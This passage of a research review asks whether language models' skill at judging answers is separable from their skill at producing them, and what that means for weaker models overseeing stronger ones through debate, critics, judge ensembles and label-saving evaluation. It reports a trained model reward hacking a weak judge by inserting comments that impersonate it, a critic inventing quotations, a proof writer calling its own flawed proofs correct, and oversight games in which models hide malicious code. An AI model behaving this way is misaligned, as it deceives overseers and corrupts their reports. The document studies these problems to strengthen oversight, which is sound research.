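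Kong and colleagues give no proof-writing scores for the trained verifier, so we don't know whether it also became better at writing proofs. If a single ability governed both judging and writing, a model that judges at least as well as GPT-5.5 should also write proofs about as well as GPT-5.5. On the doctoral-level problems, that would mean a rise from 17% to 49%. Such a rise from about 3,200 training examples seems unlikely, but only a test could rule it out. The result shows that training can greatly improve judging, but not that it can do so without also changing writing.

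### Judge training as general training

In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view, that judging is part of a model's general ability and that training a model to judge improves its other abilities. They first trained the base version of Qwen2.5-32B to imitate 20,000 examples that included step-by-step judgments by GPT-4o. They then trained it to prefer correct judgments to incorrect ones, using comparisons that GPT-4o had judged incorrectly or inconsistently.

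The trained judge scored 92.7 on RewardBench, which tests whether a model can choose the better of two replies. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Qwen's developers trained from the same base model for general use, scored 87.0. On seven general benchmarks, the trained judge averaged 83.4 and the Instruct model 83.1. Yu and colleagues conclude that a small amount of judge training can improve general capabilities about as much as large-scale training.

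Their comparison doesn't establish this. It leaves out the base model's scores, so it doesn't show how much either kind of training added. About a fifth of the training data was ordinary chat with no judging, and no comparison model was trained on that part alone. The judge's small lead also comes entirely from two Chinese-language exams. On the other five benchmarks, the judge averages 83.4 and the Instruct model averages 83.8.

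The results arguably fit better with the view that judging and generation are partly separate abilities. Two models with the same base and almost the same general scores differ by 5.7 points at judging. If general capability determined judging, they would judge about equally well. However, the gain was very uneven: the trained judge led by 11 points on reasoning, for which it had been trained on marked mathematics solutions, but had no lead on ordinary chat. It may have learned to judge certain kinds of answer rather than to judge better in general.

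Huang, Bu and colleagues (2025) found in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* that earlier fine-tuned judges could beat GPT-4 on tests resembling their training data, but were not a general substitute for it. Success on one judging test is therefore weak evidence that training has improved a general ability to evaluate.

### Training the same model in each role

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, ran an experiment much closer to the ideal. They trained two copies of each of three small Qwen2.5 models on the same mathematics problems for the same number of steps. They rewarded one copy for solving problems correctly and the other only for judging its own answers correctly. The second copy had equal numbers of right and wrong answers to judge. Both copies then solved problems from six benchmarks and judged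 solutions written by a different model.

| Model size | Judging before training | Judging after training to solve | Judging after training to judge | Solving after training to solve | Solving after training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

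Training models to solve problems barely changed their judging accuracy on average, while training them to judge raised it by 9.2 points. Yet the model copies trained only to judge solved problems about as well as those trained to solve them. The 7-billion-parameter judge did so using about a quarter as much text per problem.

Transfer from solving to judging varied widely around the average. It was 2% in the smallest model, negative in the middle one, and 87% in the largest. With only three models, this could be chance or an effect of size. If it is an effect of size, solving and judging may be much less separate in frontier models than in these.

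The trained judges may score well at solving because judges often solve a problem again to check an answer, so practice at judging would be partly practice at solving. The trained models also seem to have learned something about spotting errors. When Chen and colleagues planted mistakes in partly finished solutions and asked models to continue, the judge-trained model recovered more often than the solver-trained one. Practice at judging might transfer less to solving when the judge cannot rely on solving the problem again, as in checking a long proof.

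Chen and colleagues report plain judging accuracy, so the gains may partly reflect a change in leniency. The balanced training data would have discouraged the models from accepting or rejecting nearly everything, and correcting that habit can raise accuracy without making a model better at distinguishing good from bad.

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, found a similar imbalance in a newer model, Qwen3-8B. They trained it to solve hard mathematics problems until further training no longer helped, but it became only marginally better at checking its own solutions.

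Training the model directly to check solutions worked much better. Knowing that an answer is wrong doesn't teach a model where the reasoning failed, so Wu and Raghunathan showed one copy of the model a correct reference solution, which made the flaw easier to find. They trained another copy to give the same criticism without seeing the reference. The original model then wrote a solution and revised it in response to the trained checker's criticism, for up to 20 rounds.

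The loop solved 20.6% of one set of hard problems when the untrained model checked its own solutions, and 27.4% when the trained checker did, with the same model writing the solutions in both cases. A trained checker with half as many parameters reached 26.4%. The gain came from better criticism as well as better verdicts. Even when the researchers supplied the correct verdict on each solution, the trained checker's comments added 3.2 points more than the untrained one's.

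The experiment shows that a model can stop improving at solving while it still has a lot to learn about checking. That is hard to reconcile with the strictest version of the single-ability view, in which a model's level at one task fixes its level at the other. But the improvement doesn't prove that checking is independent of solving, because the checker could also have learned more mathematics from the reference solutions.

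Training can even improve one part of judging while leaving another unchanged. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek first trained a verifier to give proofs the same scores as experts did. The verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score for an imaginary reason, so the researchers added a reward for finding real errors. The quality of its explanations rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its scores were no more accurate. (The model that rated the explanations also supplied the reward, so the improvement may be somewhat overstated.)

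Shao and colleagues then trained a proof-writing model, starting from the verifier. When asked to write a proof and assess it together, this model tended to call its own proof correct, even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. The researchers had to reward honest self-assessment as well as good proofs. Training to write may have weakened the model's ability to check, or the model may have kept the ability without applying it to its own work.

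### Whether small models know more than their verdicts suggest

Training experiments measure what a model does, but a model might contain information that its verdicts don't reflect. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose the semantic capacity asymmetry hypothesis, that accurate evaluation needs much less capacity than generation. On this view, a small model may internally represent the difference between good and bad answers even if it cannot write a good answer or a sensible verdict.

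They tested the hypothesis with probes. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called hidden states. A probe is a small separate classifier that learns to predict something from them. In its simplest form,

P(good answer) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is a condensed version of the hidden states and σ again gives a probability. The weights w and the constant b come from fitting the probe to labelled examples. The language model itself doesn't change.

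To make the examples, the researchers had Llama-3-8B answer mathematics and science questions, and had DeepSeek-V3 score each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including logic, factual accuracy and fluency. They then prompted small models to score the same answers, and compared the scores the models wrote with the predictions of probes fitted to those models' hidden states.

For Qwen3-1.7B on two sets of math problems, GSM8K and MATH, the probes separated high scores from low ones with an average F1 of 80 across the five qualities, compared with 52 for asking the model directly. A classifier that called every answer poor would score about 45, so the model's own verdicts contained little information.

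One objection is that the probe, rather than the language model, may supply the judging skill. Hidden states record many features of a text, such as its length, vocabulary and layout. A probe trained on labelled examples can learn which of these features go with high scores, even if the language model never combined them into a judgment of quality. Li and colleagues used simple probes to reduce this risk, but this doesn't remove it entirely.

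The main comparison is inconclusive. RoBERTa, an older language model, did far worse than the probes when fine-tuned on the same labels, but it had apparently learned almost nothing from the few examples available. Its scores for separating good from poor answers were all between 43 and 47, about what it would get by giving every answer the same label. A better control would fit the same probes to a copy of the small model with random weights, to measure how much the text and the labels contribute on their own.

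Testing the probes on new problems gives stronger evidence for the objection. Li and colleagues fitted probes on GSM8K and tested them on MATH, and vice versa. They describe the scores as comparable to the originals, but the average for Qwen3-1.7B fell from 80 to 46, below the score from simply asking the model. Each probe may have learned cues specific to one set of problems. The model may also represent quality in both sets but in different ways, so the drop doesn't show that the information is missing.

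The labels came from DeepSeek-V3, so the probes learned to predict another model's scores, not whether answers were correct. The experiments compared two ways of getting a judgment out of a small model, but did not compare how well it judges with how well it solves the same problems. The results make it plausible that small models could judge better than their written verdicts suggest, but they don't establish that evaluation needs less capacity than generation.

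### Recall and recognition from the same training data

Davidson and colleagues controlled what the models learned instead of probing finished models. In the experiment with invented facts, models were trained on ten differently worded statements of each fact, but not on answering or judging questions about it. Any difference between producing a fact and confirming it therefore came from how the models used the same training sentences.

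The models' error in predicting the training sentences fell steadily while the gap between confirming and producing facts opened and closed, so ordinary measures of training progress did not reveal the gap. During later training on unrelated facts, the models' prediction error on the original sentences rose as they lost the ability to produce the original facts, but it was a poor indicator of whether they could still confirm them.

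A single store of knowledge can produce different learning curves for confirming and producing answers. Suppose training gives each possible answer a strength. The model confirms any answer with a strength above 1, but produces only the strongest answer, and only if its strength is above 3. It can then confirm an answer with a strength of 2 but not produce it, which explains why models learn to confirm an answer before they can produce it. If unrelated training lowers an answer from 4 to 2, the model can no longer produce it but still confirms it. If an update leaves the old answer at 2 and raises the new one to 5, the model produces only the new answer but confirms both, as Davidson and colleagues found.

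All three findings could therefore come from one memory that the model uses in two ways. Davidson and colleagues suggest treating the production and verification of facts as distinct capabilities. This is sensible for testing, since a model's score on one can be a poor predictor of its score on the other. But their results don't show that a developer could improve verification without strengthening the same memory.

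They also looked for the pattern in frontier models, using facts that vary in how widely they are published: stock prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. Again, the gap appeared mainly for facts with moderate coverage. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the correct score 50% of the time, accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. More reasoning did not close the gap, which is consistent with the limit being what a model remembers.

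Smaller versions of the same models had larger gaps. They kept more of their ability to accept true statements than of their ability to reject false ones, so shrinking a model seems to make it more lenient in judging facts as well as less knowledgeable.

### Checking an answer and acting on the check

A model that can check an answer may still not act on the result. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied this by giving models answers from outside sources, such as a calculator. For example, the correct answer to 4 × 28 + 15 is 127. If the calculator reports 138, the model can reject it from the last digit alone, because 4 × 8 + 5 ends in 7. If it reports 137, the last digit is correct, so the model has to do the whole calculation to find the error.

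One study used separate trials on the same problems to measure how often a model solved a problem alone, judged a supplied answer correctly, and adopted a supplied answer as its own. The experiments covered 12 models and eight subjects. On logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong answers they correctly rejected when asked to judge them. On some science problems, the rate reached 99.4%.

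Kawada and Kellis describe the effect of a supplied answer with a formula. If q(y) is the probability a model gives to answer y before seeing any outside evidence, its probability afterwards is

p(y) ∝ q(y)^w × e^φ(y)

Here φ(y) is the boost from the evidence, which is zero for every answer except the supplied one, and w is the weight on the model's original probabilities. A model that followed the rules of probability would have w = 1. In the arithmetic tests, w was between 0.20 and 0.65. Suppose a model initially assigns the correct answer 20 times the probability of a wrong one. With w = 0.4, that ratio shrinks to 20^0.4, or about 3.3, so the wrong answer needs a much smaller boost to overtake the correct one.

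High adoption rates alone don't show that models check an answer and then ignore the result. Because the trials were separate, a model may not have checked when nobody asked it to, or may have treated the supplied answer as an instruction. The stronger evidence comes from changing the models' internal states. In a Llama model, Kawada and Kellis found a pattern in the hidden states that showed whether the model considered an answer valid. Strengthening or weakening this pattern left the model's final answer almost unchanged, but the same kind of intervention did change the answer in a Gemma model.

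This adds a second problem for the probing results, because a probe can find information that is in a model but doesn't affect its decisions. It also suggests why practice at judging might improve problem solving in one case and not another, since it would help only if the model's checks influence its answers while it works. Chen and colleagues' judge-trained models recovered from planted mistakes, so their checks apparently did influence their answers. DeepSeek's proof writer began with a verifier's skills but needed a further reward before it assessed its own proofs honestly.

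Models may therefore differ in whether they act on a check, which neither a standard generation test nor a judging test measures. Two models could be equally good at solving problems alone and at judging answers when asked, but one might reject a faulty tool's output while the other copies it.

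## What the answer means for oversight by weaker judges

The more a model's judging skill depends on its general capability, the harder it is for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. There are two opposing arguments about how serious this problem is for scalable oversight.

### The pessimistic and optimistic arguments

The pessimistic argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. How well a model evaluates depends mostly on its general capability.
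2. The supervisor has less general capability than the model it supervises.
3. More capable models make errors that are harder to find.
4. Therefore, the supervisor's verdicts become less reliable as the gap between the two models grows, until they are worthless.

On the optimistic argument, the first premise is false. General capability doesn't explain all the differences in how well models judge, and training can improve judging skill directly. Developers could therefore take a weaker model that they have good reason to believe won't deceive them and train it as a specialist judge.

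The first premise has some support. In the product test on 23 models' published scores, the estimated correlation between generation and evaluation was about 1, or 0.92 to 0.96 with different generation tests. But a correlation across existing models doesn't limit what training can achieve. Training raised the d′ of Kong and colleagues' proof verifier by 0.88, more than the 0.71 difference between the best and worst judges on their main test, although the two figures come from different sets of proofs.

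In scalable oversight, the supervisor is by definition less capable than the generator, but it can have other advantages. It can spend longer on an answer than the generator did, run the code, consult a reference solution, or ask another strong model for criticism.

The third premise is only partly right. Judges miss more errors in stronger generators' answers, but some of this may be because the answers are unfamiliar. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) used three methods to train each of three models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, to choose between a right and a wrong answer from the same generator. The weaker generators solved 17% to 26% of the mathematics problems and the stronger ones 42% to 50%. All nine judges trained on the weaker generators' answers did worse on the stronger generators' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

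Eight of the nine judges that learned from the stronger generators did slightly better on those generators' answers than on the weaker ones', which suggests that the stronger generators' errors were not simply harder to find. Retraining on the newer answers recovered between 0.3 and 7.6 points. But retraining requires knowing which of the stronger model's answers are right, and a supervisor may have no way to find out.

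Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if a supervisor must judge about as well as the model it supervises. But a supervisor just has to judge well enough for the task. Deciding whether a program deletes a user's files doesn't necessarily take more skill when a better programmer wrote the program. This reply works best when the difficulty of the task is fixed. If a generator is trying to get bad work accepted, it can choose where to hide the flaw, so the judge needs more skill as the generator becomes more capable.

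### How much specialised skill makes up for a gap

A simple model shows how much depends on the first premise. Let a language model's judging skill be

J = λg + √(1 − λ²) × s

Here g is general capability and s is skill specific to judging. They are uncorrelated, and each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across language models. The loading of judging on general capability is λ, and the weight on s gives J a standard deviation of 1 as well.

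Suppose the generator has a g of 2 and the judge has a g of 0. The average s of models at the generator's level is 0, so their expected judging skill is 2λ. The judge reaches that level if

s = 2λ / √(1 − λ²)

The table gives the result for several values of λ. The last column uses a fixed standard, J = 0.5, instead of the generator's level.

| λ | Share of judging variance that is specific | s needed to match the generator's level | Models with that much s | s needed if J = 0.5 is good enough |
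|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10% | 6.1 | Fewer than 1 in a billion | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 4.1 | 1 in 55,000 | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 36% | 2.7 | 1 in 260 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 64% | 1.5 | 1 in 15 | 0.6 |

If λ is 0.95, a developer has no realistic hope of finding an existing model that judges well enough to match the generator's level. If λ is 0.6, the developer would need to test about 15 models of the judge's general capability to find one. But if a J of 0.5 is good enough for the task, about 1 model in 18 would have the 1.6 units of specific skill required, even with λ at 0.95. How good the judge has to be can therefore matter as much as whether evaluation is separable.

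The required skill also grows in proportion to the gap. For each unit of general capability the generator gains, the judge needs another 3.0 units of s if λ is 0.95, or 0.75 if λ is 0.6. A given amount of specialisation therefore makes up for a gap of a certain size, but a judge that has to match an ever-improving generator would need to keep specialising.

These figures assume that the relationship is linear, that g and s are normally distributed, that one specific skill serves every kind of judging, and that the judge works alone. The comparison is with an average model at the generator's level, and the generator itself may judge better or worse than that. The column of frequencies also assumes that developers choose among existing models. Training could give a judge more specific skill than any existing model has, although nobody has measured those gains in these units.

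The right value of λ is uncertain. If generation is used as a proxy for general capability, the lowest earlier estimate, 0.92, would require 4.7 units of s. This result favours the pessimists, but the estimate comes from 23 older, general-purpose models.

### Early experiments with weak judges

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on nine tasks, with 128 two-option questions from each. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for the answers. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and the small open model Gemma 7B. In consultancy, one copy of Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could ask it questions. In debate, two copies argued for opposite answers.

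Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. Half of the consultants were arguing for a wrong answer, so this was an easy test for debate. Comparing debate with the judge answering alone is more informative. When the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B. On text questions without hidden information, GPT-3.5 did better with debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and Gemma 7B did better alone. More capable models tended to be better judges.

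In a variation, the adviser chose which answer to defend. Judges found the adviser about equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong, so training it on their verdicts could have reinforced its mistakes. When an opponent argued back, judges caught far more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, related skill at oversight to general skill more directly. They had models play games in which one side tries to evade oversight and the other tries to prevent this. In their account, a model needs a minimum of general skill to play at all. Above that minimum, its skill at the game rises linearly with its general skill, then levels off once more general skill brings no further reward.

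In debate, judges improved as their general skill rose, but debaters did not become more persuasive as theirs did. In the game where one side hid malicious behaviour in a program and the other looked for it, the hiding side gained more from general skill. In all the games, oversight became less likely to succeed as the overseen model grew stronger relative to the overseer.

These results fit the first pessimistic premise, but the approach partly assumes it because it predicts skill at oversight from general skill alone. A judge that does better than its general skill predicts therefore counts as a deviation from the line. Optimists hope for the upper plateau, where the judge has reached the task's ceiling and a more capable generator gains no further advantage over the judge.

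### When a critic helps a weak judge

A stronger model can also help a weaker judge by criticising the answer being judged. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on 976 programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. One copy of the stronger model wrote and defended an answer. Another copy decided for itself whether it agreed and argued for its view. The judge then marked the answer correct or incorrect. The comparison condition, called consultancy, had no critic.

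The judges' scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and for incorrect answers. The last two columns of the table give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done its own checking, based on a review of the transcripts.

| Debater and judge | Task | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from debate, in points | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
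| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 29% | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 13% | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 65% | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 59% | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | 52% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant, although the gain for Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. These gains came mainly from judges accepting fewer wrong answers.

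*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, summarizes the pattern as a capability threshold that judges have to pass. The table supports this only loosely. Gemini 3 Flash solved just 13% of the puzzles alone, yet debate still helped it a great deal. The puzzles are much harder than the programming problems, so the solve rates aren't directly comparable, but a judge can evidently benefit from a critic without being able to do the task itself.

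Under the paper's more specific explanation, the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says. Both conditions held in the first three pairings and failed in the last two, so the five pairings cannot show which matters more. The generation-verification gap did not predict the outcome, because the debater was better at checking answers than at producing them in every pairing.

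In one programming problem, a critic gave the judge one small claim to check, so the judge didn't have to search the whole program for a flaw. The task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The proposed program rejected s only if it was smaller than n, but the critic pointed out that the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. The judge worked through the case of n = 3 and s = 3, found that the sum must be at least 5, and changed its verdict.

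In another case, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when its input was 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, ignored this and replied with a table of checks that wrongly credited the program with a special rule for 0. As in Kawada and Kellis's experiments, having the right information did not ensure that the model used it.

In the successful pairings, the judges' scores came within 3 points of the critic's own. Debate therefore worked largely by passing on the stronger model's judgement, so it depends less on the judge's general capability and more on the critic's honesty. These critics chose their own side and received no reward for misleading anyone.

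### Training against a weak judge

Using a judge's verdicts as the training reward is a harder test, because the generator can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, a problem called reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic prevents it. They trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge stayed the same throughout and solved 67% of the problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

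In one version, the model only wrote solutions for the judge. In the other, it also learned to act as a critic, whose reward rose as the judge's confidence in the solution fell. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the solutions got worse. The correlation between its verdicts and the truth fell steadily, though the judge had not changed. The model had learned tricks such as inserting comments that impersonated the judge. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training.

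With a critic, the judge remained accurate for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers, so the critic recovered about 45% of the loss from using a weak judge. The more important benefit was that accuracy stayed near its peak, because on a task without known answers, developers could not tell when to stop training before accuracy collapsed.

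The researchers also weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning step by step and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. The judge then lost accuracy faster. Letting the generator reply to the critic offset most of this loss, and the final solutions were nearly as accurate as those from training with the normal judge and a single critique. Elasky and colleagues had found no benefit from replies, but their models were not learning to win. In this experiment, the critic learned to invent quotations from the solution when the judge was weakened, and a reply may help when there are false claims to expose.

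A weak judge does not have to fail once the generator surpasses it, but it is vulnerable to the critic as well as the generator. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won nearly every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers think critics will exploit the judge unless something restrains them. A limit of up to 150 words was enough to prevent this here, but it could also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

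Another experiment showed that it is hard to pass on a correct judgement. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately when the researchers rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. A critic that can tell whether a solution is correct may still need a judge that can follow its explanation.

### Combining weak judges

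Several weak judges can sometimes replace one strong judge. *Weaver* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen) combined more than 30 verifiers on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Individually, the verifiers were right 43% to 62% of the time. They were right 91% of the time when at least 20 agreed, and 48% of the time when they were evenly split.

Weaver, their system, turns each verifier's score into a yes or a no, drops verifiers that nearly always give the same verdict, and gives more weight to the reliable ones. It estimates reliability from how often the verifiers agree. To see how this can work, score each acceptance as 1 and each rejection as −1, and let m₁₂ be the average product of the scores of judges 1 and 2. If half the answers are right, and the judges are equally accurate on right and wrong answers and make their mistakes independently, then

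a₁² = m₁₂ × m₁₃ / m₂₃

where a₁ is twice judge 1's accuracy, minus 1. If the three judges are 80%, 70% and 60% accurate, the average products are 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08. The formula gives a₁ = 0.6 and therefore the correct accuracy of 80%, without anyone having marked an answer. This is the same reasoning that Spearman applied to tests, with the truth in the role of the common factor.

In the main experiments, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question. On GPQA Diamond, its first answer was right 43% of the time, and its most common answer 46%. At least one of the 100 answers was right for 83% of the questions, and Weaver selected a right one for 72%. Weaver's average over all the benchmarks was 87.7%, about a point above o3-mini, which was much more expensive to train. Saad-Falcon and colleagues then trained a model with only 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's combined verdicts.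 It kept up to 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy, so a very small model can judge answers well on the kinds of question it was trained on.

These results only partly demonstrate oversight by weaker judges. The largest verifiers had 72 billion parameters, about as many as the generator. The system also needed correct labels for 1% of the data to set the minimum score that counted as a yes. Finally, the generator was not trying to fool the verifiers, and a generator that was could look for mistakes they share.

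Shared mistakes limit any such combination. In the three-judge example, suppose judges 1 and 2 also make some of the same errors, which raises m₁₂ from 0.24 to 0.40. The formula then gives judge 1 an accuracy of 89% instead of 80%, because it counts the extra agreement as evidence of accuracy.

Adding more judges does not remove shared errors either. If n equally good judges score an answer and the errors in their scores correlate at ρ, averaging the scores multiplies d′ by

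√( n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) )

If 30 judges are each 60% accurate and their errors are independent, their averaged judgment is 92% accurate. If their errors correlate at 0.3, it is 67% accurate, and even an unlimited number of judges would reach only 68%.

Using judges from a different model family is a natural way to reduce shared errors, and Lu and colleagues found that checking across families brought larger gains. Research on debate has made little use of this. In all five pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, the generator, critic and judge came from the same family, as did the models in the training experiment on mathematics. In the 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than its capability would suggest, possibly because they favoured their own family. Developers may find it easiest to trust their own earlier model, but it could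 easily miss the same errors as the newer one. A different family doesn't guarantee independence, since companies train their models on much of the same public text.

### How many correct labels a judge can save

Developers also use judges to estimate how good a new model is. Paying experts to mark every answer is expensive, while a judge's verdicts are cheap but biased. A standard compromise is to collect the judge's verdicts on many answers and use a smaller number of expert labels to correct the bias:

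estimated accuracy = average verdict on the large set + average of (truth − verdict) on the labelled set

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how much such methods can save. Let b be the share of the new model's answers that are right, and let A be the share of its answers on which the judge's verdict is correct. If A is at least 0.5 and no higher than b, the squared correlation ρ² between verdicts and truth is at most 0.5. The judge's verdicts can multiply the value of the expert labels by at most

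1 / (1 − ρ²)

which is then no more than 2. So if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, it can at best halve the number of expert labels needed, however many verdicts it gives. The proof covers every unbiased method that uses randomly chosen answers and yes-or-no verdicts.

The saving is often much smaller. Suppose a new model gets 90% of questions right, and a judge accepts 95% of its right answers and rejects 45% of its wrong ones. The judge's verdicts are also 90% correct, but ρ² is only 0.18, so the judge saves about 18% of the labels. A judge that accepts everything is also 90% correct but saves no labels. Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU and on chat replies. With yes-or-no verdicts, the best possible saving exceeded half only when leading models judged a much weaker one.

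Judges can also misrank models stronger than themselves. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and developers use its answers as the answer key. Model A gets the same 80 right and 15 of the other 20, for a true score of 95. Model B gets the same 80 right and 5 of the other 20, for a true score of 85. The key is wrong on those 20 questions, so correct answers to them are marked wrong and incorrect answers are marked right. A therefore scores 85 and B scores 95, which ranks B above A.

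The theorem depends on the judge being no more accurate at judging than the new model is at answering. Dorner and colleagues point out that the limit can be higher if judging is much easier than answering, or if developers have enough data to train a specialised evaluator. For their method of combining verdicts and labels, the limit becomes 2/ε if the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model it evaluates. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could therefore make each expert label worth up to four. The limit depends on the judge's accuracy, not on whether evaluation is separable.

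The result concerns estimates of a model's overall accuracy. A judge that saves few labels might still be useful for rejecting individual bad answers if it catches enough of them.

### Weak models in place of human overseers

Many oversight experiments use a weak model to represent a human supervisor. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides correct and flawed solutions for such experiments in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, an invented language with a strictly logical grammar. Experts checked the solutions and described the errors in many of them. Recchia and colleagues suggest that models that do poorly on part of the collection could judge more capable models on that part.

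The table compares a weak model, the best model tested and a human expert on two parts of the collection. The balanced accuracies are calculated from the published rates.

| Material | Judge | Correct items accepted | Flawed items rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 24% | 62% |
| Medical answers | Clinician | 92% | 44% | 68% |
| Medical answers | o3-mini | 100% | 78% | 89% |
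| Lojban sentences | Llama 3.3 70B | 83% | 59% | 71% |
| Lojban sentences | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% | 92% | 81% |
| Lojban sentences | Lojban expert | 99% | 87% | 93% |

On the medical answers, plain accuracy was 45% for Llama, 58% for the clinician and 84% for o3-mini. Plain accuracy exaggerates Llama's disadvantage because 72% of these answers were flawed. By balanced accuracy, Llama looks like a reasonable substitute for the clinician.

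Llama looks much less suitable as a stand-in for a human judge when the judge also has to say what is wrong. In 5% of the flawed medical answers, Llama identified the same error as the experts, compared with 34% for the clinician and 66% for o3-mini. Another model decided whether each description matched the experts'. A critic that points to a specific flaw might help a clinician who can follow the point, but not Llama. In that case, an experiment with Llama as the judge could underestimate how well the method works for people.

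The bias of a model standing in for a human judge can also change with the subject. Llama accepted every correct medical answer but rejected 46% of the correct solutions to graduate-level science questions. An oversight method that works by making a judge more sceptical might therefore improve Llama's judgments in medicine and worsen them in science, regardless of how it would affect a person's.

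o3-mini judged answers to the medical questions better than a clinician did, even though GPT-4 mostly got these questions wrong and clinicians who could look things up online spent a median of 29 minutes on each. In Lojban, however, the expert was still well ahead of every model. A weak model may therefore stand in for a human overseer in one field but not in another. Before relying on one, researchers would need to check that it misjudges the same answers as people do, because two judges can have the same score and make entirely different mistakes.
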